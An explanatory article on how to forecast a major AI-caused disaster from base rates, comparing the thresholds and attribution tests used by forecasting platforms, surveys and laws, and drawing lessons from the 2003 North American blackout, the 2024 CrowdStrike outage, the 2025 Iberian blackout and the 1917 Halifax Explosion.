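# Forecasting a major AI-caused disaster in the next few years from past infrastructure failures

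## What is being forecast

Forecasting an artificial intelligence (AI) disaster means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause or enable an event that kills many people or destroys a great deal of wealth, and how large the loss would be. A near-term AI disaster is a single such event within about five years, with deaths or damage above a stated threshold and AI as a necessary cause.

AI-caused events that large are too rare to estimate a frequency from, so forecasters use the history of other technologies. Examples include the North American blackout of August 2003, which left parts of the United States without power for four days, and the Halifax Explosion of December 1917, in which a munitions ship blew up in a Canadian harbour and killed at least 1,782 people. Power grids are a sensible place to look because, in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting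 Major Risks from AI*, forecasters most often expected a major AI harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the event in question. The base rate is how often the event occurred in that class, per year or per unit of use. Both depend on the forecaster's choices. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk?*, a group of forecasters estimating the chance of a natural pandemic started from four pandemics in the last 100 years, a base rate of 4% a year: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. The Spanish flu of 1918–1920 fell just outside that window. A window of about 105 years would include it, raising the count to five and the base rate to 4.8%.

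A forecast also needs a threshold, the number of deaths or amount of damage at which an event counts, and an attribution test, the rule for deciding whether AI caused it. Without both, nobody can tell whether the forecast came true or check its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Checking this takes many settled questions. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and the answer was no. That result does little to show whether 1% was a better forecast than 10%.

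### From a yearly rate to a chance

Base rates usually come per year, while forecasts cover several years. Suppose disasters of some kind arrive at an average rate of r a year, and the chance is the same at every moment whatever has happened before. Cut a period of t years into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rt/n of containing a disaster, so the chance that all n slices pass quietly is (1 − rt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, that product approaches exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

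P = 1 − exp(−rt)

The formula is standard in earthquake engineering. *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States* gives the example of a site that averages one strong earthquake a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%, rather than 100%, because some years have two or three and others have none. When rt is small, the formula gives nearly the same result as simple multiplication. For example, a rate of 2% a year gives 9.5% over five years, against 10% from multiplication. The two pandemic rates above give 18% and 21% over five years.

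Solving the formula for the annual rate, r = −ln(1 − P)/t, makes forecasts with different horizons comparable. For illustration, a 10% chance over five years implies a rate of 2.1% a year and a 50% chance over 25 years implies 2.8%, so the two forecasts nearly agree.

This model's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate. The US Geological Survey's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* explains that the model's results do not depend on the time since the last event, and contrasts it with models in which the chance changes with time. For AI, the worry is instead that the rate may climb because people are handing more and more work to the systems. Replacing rt with the sum of the rates for each year accounts for this. If, purely for illustration, the rate is 1% in the first year and doubles every year after that, the five rates add up to 0.31 and the five-year chance is 27%. With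 a constant rate of 1%, it would be 4.9%.

### How large is "major"?

Forecasters have not settled on a size. Four recent efforts use four different thresholds, and the gaps between them are enormous.

Manifold is a website where users write questions and bet play money on the answers. Its question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires $1 billion of damage, with each death counted as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

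The same institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026, a dashboard of forecasts made by leading AI models. AIRO has several levels of severity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause "catastrophic" harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

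Dividing each damage figure by the matching number of deaths gives the price that the threshold implicitly puts on a death.

| Forecast | Deaths | Damage | Implied dollars per death | How harm adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | Single event; deaths and damage combined |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | An "AI-driven event" |
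| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO example | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million | Cumulative harm from incidents; illness also counts |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | All harm from one kind of risk over five years; other harms also count |

The highest price per death is 20,000 times the lowest. Only the Manifold figure was explicitly chosen as an exchange rate, although the AIRO amounts are also meant as equivalents. In the other two, the price results from the choice of two round numbers, but it still determines which events count. Under LEAP's wording, an accident that kills 50 people and causes little damage counts, while a software failure that costs $90 billion and kills nobody does not. The Delphi scale, by contrast, ranks a loss of just over $100 billion with no deaths beside the death of a million people, so an event can reach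 "catastrophic" much more easily through financial losses than through deaths.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at each level might not be equivalent. They drew partly on a harm scale described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which does not claim that a given level means the same across kinds of harm. The full rubric, which MIT FutureTech has published, covers ten kinds of harm, including harm to privacy and democratic norms, and the experts were told to use the highest level that applied. An authoritarian lock-in that killed no one would therefore qualify. The rubric also leaves a gap between "severe" financial loss, which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which starts at $100 billion.

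Lawmakers have set lower thresholds. The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act originally required 100 people or $1 billion. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act uses more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. OpenAI uses two sets of thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, adopts the 50-death and $1 billion thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

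Damage also needs a definition. A commenter on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of prediction questions, pointed out that technology companies lost on the order of $1 trillion in market value when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular. If falling share prices counted as damage, that loss would pass every dollar threshold in the table. Manifold's criteria generally exclude stock market swings, but some other questions don't specify whether they count.

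### When AI counts as the cause

The narrowest attribution tests count only malfunctions. Two Metaculus questions cover AI malfunctions before 2032, one with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion and the other with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, both require that the AI system behaved unexpectedly, that nobody ordered it to do harm, and that human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system, was not the cause. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause…* similarly excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Inquiries into large accidents often find poor supervision, so these rules could disqualify a good share of real disasters.

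Broader tests also count misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose. The Delphi study has a category for weapons and cyberattacks, and LEAP's forecasters listed deliberate weaponization among the likely sources of a harm event. The $1 billion question on Manifold counts a disaster that a person told an AI to cause, but only if the AI did the planning. The event does not count if the AI served only as a research assistant.

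A necessary-cause test counts any event that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI, regardless of who or what was to blame. A hypothetical blackout the size of the one in 2003 shows how the tests differ. If an AI system running the grid disconnects the wrong lines for reasons nobody foresaw, the event passes all of these tests. If the operators knew about the fault and left the system in charge, a malfunction-only test rejects the event, but a necessary-cause test accepts it because the lights would have stayed on without the AI. If saboteurs used AI to write their attack code, a test that includes misuse accepts the event, but the result of a necessary-cause test depends on whether they could have managed without AI, which may be impossible to determine even after a long investigation.

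Some question writers avoid the counterfactual by asking who was at fault. In Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, copied from a list by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, AI must be the "primary cause" of harm within a three-day period. A collapsed bridge counts if an AI designed it and no human reviewed the design. If an engineer approved the design, the collapse doesn't count because the engineer is at fault, though it could count under the necessary-cause test.

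Under California's test, a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, but it must do so through one of the kinds of conduct listed in AGORA's text of the law: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user. An accidental error by an AI managing a power grid appears to fit none of these, even though LEAP's forecasters considered infrastructure errors among the most likely events.

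Forecasts also differ in whether they add up deaths from separate incidents. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents. Its creator later ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count as they accumulated, even if the fleet were safer than human drivers. Under that ruling, the question could resolve yes even if AI had saved lives overall and nothing resembling a disaster had happened. The probability that cumulative harm reaches a threshold is always at least as high as the probability that a single event does, and it can be far higher when the harm comes from many small incidents.

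### Two past disasters against the thresholds

Suppose that AI had caused the 2003 blackout and the Halifax Explosion, and both passed every attribution test. Estimates of the blackout's cost in the United States run from $4 billion to $10 billion. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths in New York City than expected for those days. The Halifax Explosion killed a confirmed 1,782 people and injured about 9,000. Global News' *Today in history* puts the property damage at $35 million in 1917 dollars. WCB Nova Scotia's *First WCB annual report describes worker impact of Halifax Explosion* converts other 1917 sums at a factor of about 14, which would make the damage roughly half a billion Canadian dollars today.

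| Threshold | 2003 blackout | Halifax Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Passes on damage | Passes on deaths |
| LEAP | Passes only if excess deaths count | Passes on deaths |
| AIRO example | Falls short | Falls short |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | Falls short (rates as "severe") | Falls short (rates as "severe") |

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 would meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths only if excess deaths are counted. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports seven officially confirmed deaths in Spain and a further 160 excess deaths. The larger figure is uncertain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% confidence interval from −35 to 330, so the data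 are also consistent with no excess deaths.

The kind of loss also matters, because California's threshold counts only damage to property or its loss. One breakdown of the 2003 blackout's costs, with a midpoint of $6.4 billion, attributes $4.2 billion to lost income and less than $1 billion to lost or spoiled goods. A blackout that costs several times Manifold's $1 billion threshold might therefore fall short of California's, depending on how much of the utilities' $1 billion to $2 billion in costs was property damage.

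Neither disaster comes near the two upper thresholds. It would take 56 Halifax Explosions to kill 100,000 people, and 22 blackouts, at the highest cost estimate, to reach $220 billion. Cases like these can supply a base rate for the Manifold and LEAP questions. For AIRO's example level or the Delphi study's "catastrophic" level, a forecaster has to extrapolate from recorded losses to much larger ones.

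## How the 2003 blackout happened

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where a computer program had stalled and trees had grown too tall. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, appointed by both governments, reconstructed the afternoon almost second by second in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) and concluded that the blackout was preventable.

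### Ninety minutes without alarms

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. No operator can watch every switch and voltage reading, so control-room software sounds an alarm when a line disconnects or a reading passes a limit. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up until the buffers overflowed, and the software produced no more alarms. FirstEnergy had no system to warn operators that the alarm software had failed, so the absence of alarms made the grid appear normal.

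When the server running FirstEnergy's alarm software failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was already stalled when it moved, so the backup did not restore the alarms, and 13 minutes later it failed too. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the first server at 15:08. They saw that all the expected processes were running and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. Meanwhile, the rest of the system mostly kept collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring organisations, which therefore had a better picture of FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did.

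The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, should have provided a second check. It had software that estimated the state of the grid from measurements and then tested what would happen if another line failed. Around midday an analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs to fix an error, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but by then a line in southern Ohio had failed and the model did not include the failure, so it could not reach a solution. The software returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout became unstoppable.

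Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines, which belonged to the main high-voltage network supplying Cleveland. The task force found that the lines failed because trees had grown into the space that FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. The usual account blames overloaded lines that heated up and sagged into the trees, but the task force found only that sag may have contributed. The first line failed while carrying just 44% of its rated load, and the other two failed at 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

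FirstEnergy received several phone calls that pointed to the problem. The neighbouring utility American Electric Power called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the report. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes. A tree-trimming crew saw one of the three tree contacts but reported the wrong line. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." They discussed a full restart, which did fix the fault when it was done the next morning, but decided against it because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was precarious.

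### The last line and the next seven minutes

With the three main lines out of service, power shifted onto the smaller 138-kilovolt network, where sixteen lines eventually failed. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line, the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the south-east, disconnected while carrying more than 120% of its rating. It was disconnected by its protective relay, a device that measures voltage and current and disconnects a line when the combination indicates a fault. A short circuit produces low voltage and high current, but so does a severe overload on a weakened grid. The relay therefore worked as designed, even though the line had not touched a tree and there was no short circuit.

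Until that moment, FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off some of its customers. The task force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have been enough. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts. FirstEnergy had no equipment to shed demand automatically and did not try to do it by hand.

After Sammis–Star, the failures spread faster than anyone could respond. More lines into northern Ohio disconnected, and power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit surged the long way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Within five minutes, the same kind of relay action disconnected another thirteen important lines. Lines between Pennsylvania and New York then tripped, which cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid and left it with too little generation to meet its demand. By 16:13, at least 508 generating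 units at 265 power plants had shut down.

Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week before full power returned. The blackout cost the US between $4 billion and $10 billion. Canada lost a net 18.9 million hours of work, and its gross domestic product fell by 0.7% in August.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City. They compared deaths on the blackout days with the number expected from 1987–2005 mortality data, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%), and deaths from disease rose by 25% (12% to 41%). *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Anderson and Bell studied only New York City, so the toll across the whole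 blackout area is unknown.

### Cascades and shared flaws

After the Sammis–Star line failed, power shifted from line to line in a cascade, in which each part that fails overloads or disables the next. The blackout also had elements of a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw, without one failure having to cause another. So many lines had relays that reacted to overloads as if they were faults that the task force called the relays "the common mode of failure" that sped up the cascade's spread.

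Suppose, for illustration, that each of FirstEnergy's two servers is down for one hour in every thousand. If the failures are independent, both will be down for one hour in a million. But if the backup takes over the program that stopped the first server, it will fail nearly every time the first one does. Both will then be down for almost one hour in a thousand, and the backup will add hardly any protection. A forecaster who multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards can therefore underestimate the chance that they all fail by a factor of nearly a thousand, even if each rate is correct.

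The outage of 19 July 2024 was a common-mode failure on a much larger scale. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches for attacks on computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one of Falcon's detection features was defined as having 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every detection rule, including those used in testing, accepted any value in the 21st field. When CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed to check the 21st value, Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

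CrowdStrike had not staged the release, so the file could reach customers everywhere at the same time. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was available for 78 minutes. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices in that time, according to a Microsoft figure reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they were concentrated in large organisations such as airlines, banks and hospitals. The analytics and insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

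Hospital data give the best measure of how far the disruption reached into essential services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which it had data. The data came from network scans that the team was already running to look for signs of ransomware. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, though about 8% were down for more than two days. The scans could show that a service was offline but not whether any patient came to harm.

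Falcon also contains AI models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as separate from them. The outage therefore fails every attribution test for an AI disaster, and a count of "failures of AI-powered software" would wrongly include it.

### Perrow's explanation

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general account of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which sorts systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly leads to the next, with little slack for correcting mistakes. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large accident, even if the staff are careful. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions.

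Perrow's claim matters to a forecaster because it implies that better management can make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. The 2003 blackout supports it only in part. The grid was tightly coupled, and nobody would have planned for the combination of a stalled alarm program, a forgotten switch at MISO and an overgrown tree. But much of the task force's explanation is ordinary neglect. FirstEnergy had not trimmed its trees properly, studied how its grid would cope with several failures at once, or trained its operators for emergencies. Perrow placed power grids among the tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in fairly predictable ways, closer to dams than to nuclear plants.

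The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a better example of what he had in mind. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate it. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies no single root cause. It describes the blackout as the first of its kind because the generators disconnected in response to voltage that was too high.

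Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields but delivers no energy to users. When a plant doing this disconnects, voltage rises. If it rises far enough, other plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which removes more absorption and raises the voltage further. On 28 April 2025, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

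Several defences failed for reasons that are clear only in hindsight. Shortly before the blackout, French and Spanish operators damped swings of power across the grid, but this also raised the voltage. Spain had shunt reactors to lower the voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding, which FirstEnergy had lacked in 2003, operated in both countries, but it could not stop this blackout because the problem was excess voltage, and reducing the load on power lines tends to raise voltage further.

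Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire power supply, about 31,500 megawatts in total based on figures in the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The Sun Malaysia reported that when the panel's earlier factual report came out in October 2025, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in its findings indicated a cyberattack.

Protective equipment or software spread the damage in all three cases: relays in 2003, security software in 2024 and the generators' safety settings in 2025. This evidence seems to support Perrow's warning about safety devices more than his claim that such accidents are inevitable, since the investigators found practical remedies each time.

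### Would an AI failure look the same?

No AI system caused any of these events, so their value for forecasting an AI-caused disaster depends on what AI does in a control room. Grid operators have mostly used machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, while people or conventional software decide what to do with the forecast. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI for analysing outage reports, which its engineers had been reading and entering themselves. Relays that follow fixed rules handle most split-second disconnections of lines and generators.

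FirstEnergy's alarm software did not control the grid, but its failure removed the best chance of stopping the blackout. Operators had an hour between losing the first major line and losing Sammis–Star, and for most of that time they believed their grid was sound. An AI tool that summarised alarms or ranked them by urgency could do the same damage by leaving one out.

A faulty forecasting model could also be harder to catch than the frozen system in Ohio, which left signs that an attentive person might have noticed. For instance, the pens on some control-room charts drew flat lines because no new data reached them. A faulty model may keep producing numbers that change and look reasonable. But operators can compare a forecast with what happens a few hours later, so a persistent error should show up on an ordinary day, before an emergency.

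Shared software would make such a failure worse. American Electric Power and MISO could contradict FirstEnergy in 2003 because they did not depend on its broken alarm program. If all three had used the same AI model to interpret their data, and it had the same blind spot everywhere, their phone calls would have confirmed the mistake. In the CrowdStrike outage, one faulty update from a common supplier quickly caused thousands of simultaneous failures. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages, a simple way to reduce the risk because a fault should show up on a few machines first.

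Even if AI had run FirstEnergy's alarms, it would be hard to decide whether the AI was a necessary cause of the blackout. With working alarms, the operators would have known about the lost lines, but they would then have had to black out part of Cleveland or Akron on purpose to protect people hundreds of miles away. FirstEnergy had few switches for doing this remotely, its staff had never practised for such an emergency, and the demand they needed to cut grew with every line that failed. The task force ranks the computer failures and the tree contacts together as the most important causes. A strict judge could reasonably say that the blackout might have happened anyway.

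### What kept the damage down

Large grids can break into islands, separate areas that keep running if they have about as much generation as demand. In 2003, most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept power as one island, and another kept supplying about half of the demand in western New York. The disturbance weakened with distance, and denser networks with higher voltages absorbed it. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, there was no significant disruption in the rest of Europe apart from a brief outage in a small area of southern France.

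Variety gives computers a roughly similar protection. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected. If many vendors built their products on the same AI model, buying from several of them would no longer give the same protection.

Recovery depended on people being able to work without the failed systems. Technicians had to repair the crashed Windows machines by hand, one at a time, because they could not send the fix over the internet. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon installations of the affected type were back online, and the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation. After the 2003 blackout, grid staff likewise restarted power plants and reconnected regions step by step. The equipment was mostly intact because the relays that spread the blackout also disconnected lines and generators before the surges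 could wreck them. Restoration could take far longer after a failure or deliberate attack that destroyed large transformers.

Manual operation protects people only when operators have time to use it. In the Iberian blackout, they had less than half a minute. The ENTSO-E panel recommends generators that respond to voltage automatically and defence plans that can handle rapid changes. These remedies would move decisions from people to machines, though they don't have to involve AI. If AI took over some of that fast control, an error could take effect before anyone could question it, and past failures would be a less reliable basis for forecasting AI-caused disasters.

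### Many affected, few killed

| | 2003 blackout | CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Iberian blackout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 50 million people | About 8.5 million devices | About 55 million people |
| Speed | 7 minutes from the loss of Sammis–Star | Faulty file available for 78 minutes | 24 seconds from first loss to separation |
| Recovery | Up to 4 days in the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | About 99% within 10 days | Within a day |
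| Deaths | About 90 excess deaths in New York City; no total | No estimate | 8 reported; about 167 excess deaths in Spain |

Most deaths in blackouts come from the loss of ordinary services and from what people do to replace them. According to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, four of the eight deaths officially reported in that blackout involved dangers such as generator fumes and candle fires. The study estimated 28 to 300 excess deaths in Spain (95% credible interval), concentrated among women aged 85 and over. It found no clear excess in Portugal. Over the full week, it found no clear excess in Spain either, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

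New York City had about 8 million residents in 2003, so 90 excess deaths is about 11 per million. The central estimates for Spain and Portugal together come to about 3 per million. If an AI failure caused a similar blackout, cutting power to 50 million people for a day or so, and the death rate fell between those two values, roughly 160 to 560 people would die. This range leaves out the considerable uncertainty in each estimate, and New York, with its lifts and subways, may be a poor model for other places.

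Weather and duration could move the death toll well outside that range. The Iberian blackout came on a mild spring day, which the mortality study suggests may partly explain why its estimates are lower than those for some other outages. The same software failure could kill many more people if it happened during a severe heatwave or if the outage lasted for weeks.

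## How the Halifax Explosion happened

The explosion of a burning ship in Halifax on 6 December 1917 killed nearly 3% of the people who lived around the harbour. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 each affected at least 50 million people and probably killed a few in every million.

Halifax was Canada's main port for sending troops and supplies overseas during the First World War. Merchant ships gathered in Bedford Basin, behind nets that kept out German submarines, until warships could escort them across the Atlantic. To reach the basin, they had to pass through the Narrows, a strait with the docks and wooden houses of north Halifax on one side and the Dartmouth shore on the other. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Halifax Explosion*, the port had kept munitions ships out of the inner harbour before the war, but the British Admiralty let them in after it took command. This protected the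 ships from submarines but brought their cargoes past thousands of homes. The harbour had no special procedure for munitions ships, so nobody told other ships to wait while one passed through.

According to the Maritime Museum of the Atlantic, the French cargo ship Mont-Blanc carried about 2,500 tons of explosives and 35 tons of benzol, a motor fuel. More than nine-tenths of the explosives were picric acid, and most of the rest was TNT. Scanlon's *Source of Threat and Source of Assistance* (2000) reconstructs the ship's story from naval archives in several countries. The Mont-Blanc had come to Halifax because its top speed of seven and a half knots was too slow for the convoys leaving the United States. The benzol was in barrels on deck, above picric acid in the forward hold. A Canadian officer later testified that he could not believe the crew had stayed on board with such a cargo, but many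 ships left New York with similar cargoes in 1917.

The Norwegian ship Imo was leaving empty for New York to collect relief supplies for Belgium. It should have sailed the day before, but its coal arrived late and the harbour gates closed for the night. In the Narrows, where ships were supposed to keep to the right, it met an American steamer coming up the wrong side and then a tug towing barges. Both encounters left it too close to the Dartmouth shore, where the Mont-Blanc was coming in. In *Compagnie Generale Transatlantique v. The Ship "Imo"* (Exchequer Court of Canada, 1918), the Imo's lawyer argued that the steamer's pilot had admitted full responsibility for passing on the wrong side.

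The two ships misunderstood each other's whistle signals. Scanlon thinks the Imo was probably whistling at the steamer and the tug, while the Mont-Blanc's captain thought the signals were meant for him. He turned sharply left across the Imo's path. Moments earlier the Imo had gone into full reverse, which swung its bow to the right and into the Mont-Blanc. Both ships had reversed their engines and were barely moving when they collided, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The collision did little structural damage, but sparks flew as the hulls scraped against each other, and the Mont-Blanc caught fire.

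### Twenty minutes of fire

The ships collided at about 8:45, and the Mont-Blanc exploded shortly before 9:05. After the collision, its crew expected an explosion at any moment and rowed for Dartmouth, shouting warnings in French that few people understood. The burning ship drifted to a pier in Richmond, the industrial north end of Halifax, and crowds came to watch. Besides the crew, only a few naval officers and railway staff knew what the ship carried.

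Some of the people who went towards the fire were trying to prevent an explosion on the Picton, a ship docked nearby that was known to carry ammunition. Scanlon found that sailors tried to tow the Mont-Blanc away from the Picton and that dockworkers stayed to cover the Picton's hatches. Of the 68 dockworkers on the Picton, 55 died. The Mont-Blanc's crew knew the real danger and lost one man.

A healthy adult can walk about a mile in twenty minutes, and the blast destroyed nearly everything within half a mile. An early warning could have saved many lives, although nobody knew how long the ship would burn. The railway dispatcher Vincent Coleman stayed at his post to telegraph stations up the line to stop their trains, and the explosion killed him.

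The explosion released energy equal to about 2.9 kilotons of TNT, roughly a sixth as much as the first atomic bomb. The blast and the wave it raised in the harbour wrecked Richmond, and overturned stoves set fire to the ruins. The disaster destroyed 1,630 homes and damaged 12,000. Flying glass struck people who were watching from their windows, and surgeons removed more than 250 eyes.

The explosion injured about 9,000 people. Counts of the dead vary. An official register had 1,631 names when it closed in December 1918, and Nova Scotia Archives' *Halifax Explosion* has since raised the count to 1,782. The archive doubts that its list will ever be complete, because wartime Halifax was full of newcomers and whole families may be missing from it. Scanlon gives 1,963 deaths, and the Government of Nova Scotia's *Halifax Explosion Remembrance Book database, 1917-1918* (2024) lists 1,946 casualties.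 These differences would matter only to a forecast with a threshold close to 2,000 deaths.

### Who was at fault

The official inquiry blamed the Mont-Blanc. In April 1918, Arthur Drysdale, the judge who had led it, also heard the shipowners' claims against each other in the Exchequer Court and found the Mont-Blanc "solely to blame". On appeal, the Supreme Court of Canada held both ships equally at fault. Two of the five judges blamed only the Mont-Blanc, two blamed only the Imo, and one blamed both, according to an erratum printed by the Exchequer Court of Canada (1920). That one judge's view became the court's judgment, which the Privy Council in London upheld. Prosecutors charged the Mont-Blanc's captain, its pilot and the naval officer in charge of harbour traffic with manslaughter, but none of them was convicted.

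Scanlon points out that the inquiry dealt only with responsibility for the collision. It did not examine why the Mont-Blanc had gone through the inner harbour when it could have anchored near the entrance, away from homes, or why other ships were moving at the same time.

An AI disaster could produce the same kind of dispute. Suppose an AI system had directed traffic in Halifax and cleared both ships into the Narrows. A court might still blame the pilots, in which case the event would not count as an AI disaster under a test based on fault. Under a necessary-cause test, it would count only if a human controller would have held one ship back. The rules in 1917 did not require this, so a human might well have cleared both ships, in which case the AI would not have been a necessary cause. An AI system that applies a dangerous rule can therefore take part in a disaster that does not meet the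 definition of an AI disaster.

### Other disasters at a single site

Halifax belongs to a reference class of accidents in which stored energy or poison escapes at one site. Five later examples show the range.

| Disaster | What was stored | What set it off | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, Germany, 1921 | About 4,500 tonnes of fertiliser | Explosives used to loosen the fertiliser | 500 to 600 |
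| Texas City, United States, 1947 | About 2,100 tonnes of ammonium nitrate on a ship | A fire in the hold | At least 581 |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that evaporates easily | Water in a storage tank | 3,787 by one official count; some estimates exceed 15,000 |
| Tianjin, China, 2015 | Many hazardous chemicals in a port warehouse | Chemicals that ignited by themselves | 173, including 8 missing |
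| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | About 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in a port warehouse | A warehouse fire | About 220 |

Early death counts can be well below the final ones. *Characteristics and treatments of ocular blast injury in Tianjin explosion in China*, a study of eye injuries, gives 114 deaths for the Tianjin explosion, based on official news reports. The final count was about 50% higher.

In each case, a large hazard was close to people, and an ordinary error released it. Workers at Oppau had blasted hardened fertiliser loose thousands of times. Often someone had also relaxed or ignored a rule. Staff at the Bhopal plant had switched off the refrigeration for its tanks, the Tianjin warehouse was closer to homes than regulations allowed, and officials in Beirut left the ammonium nitrate in place for almost six years despite repeated warnings.

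The people nearby usually did not know they were close to explosive material. Spectators gathered at the dock in Texas City, as they had in Halifax. *Beirut Ammonium Nitrate Explosion* reports that the firefighters sent to the warehouse did not know it held explosive material, that bystanders filmed the fire, and that no one warned the public to leave or take shelter.

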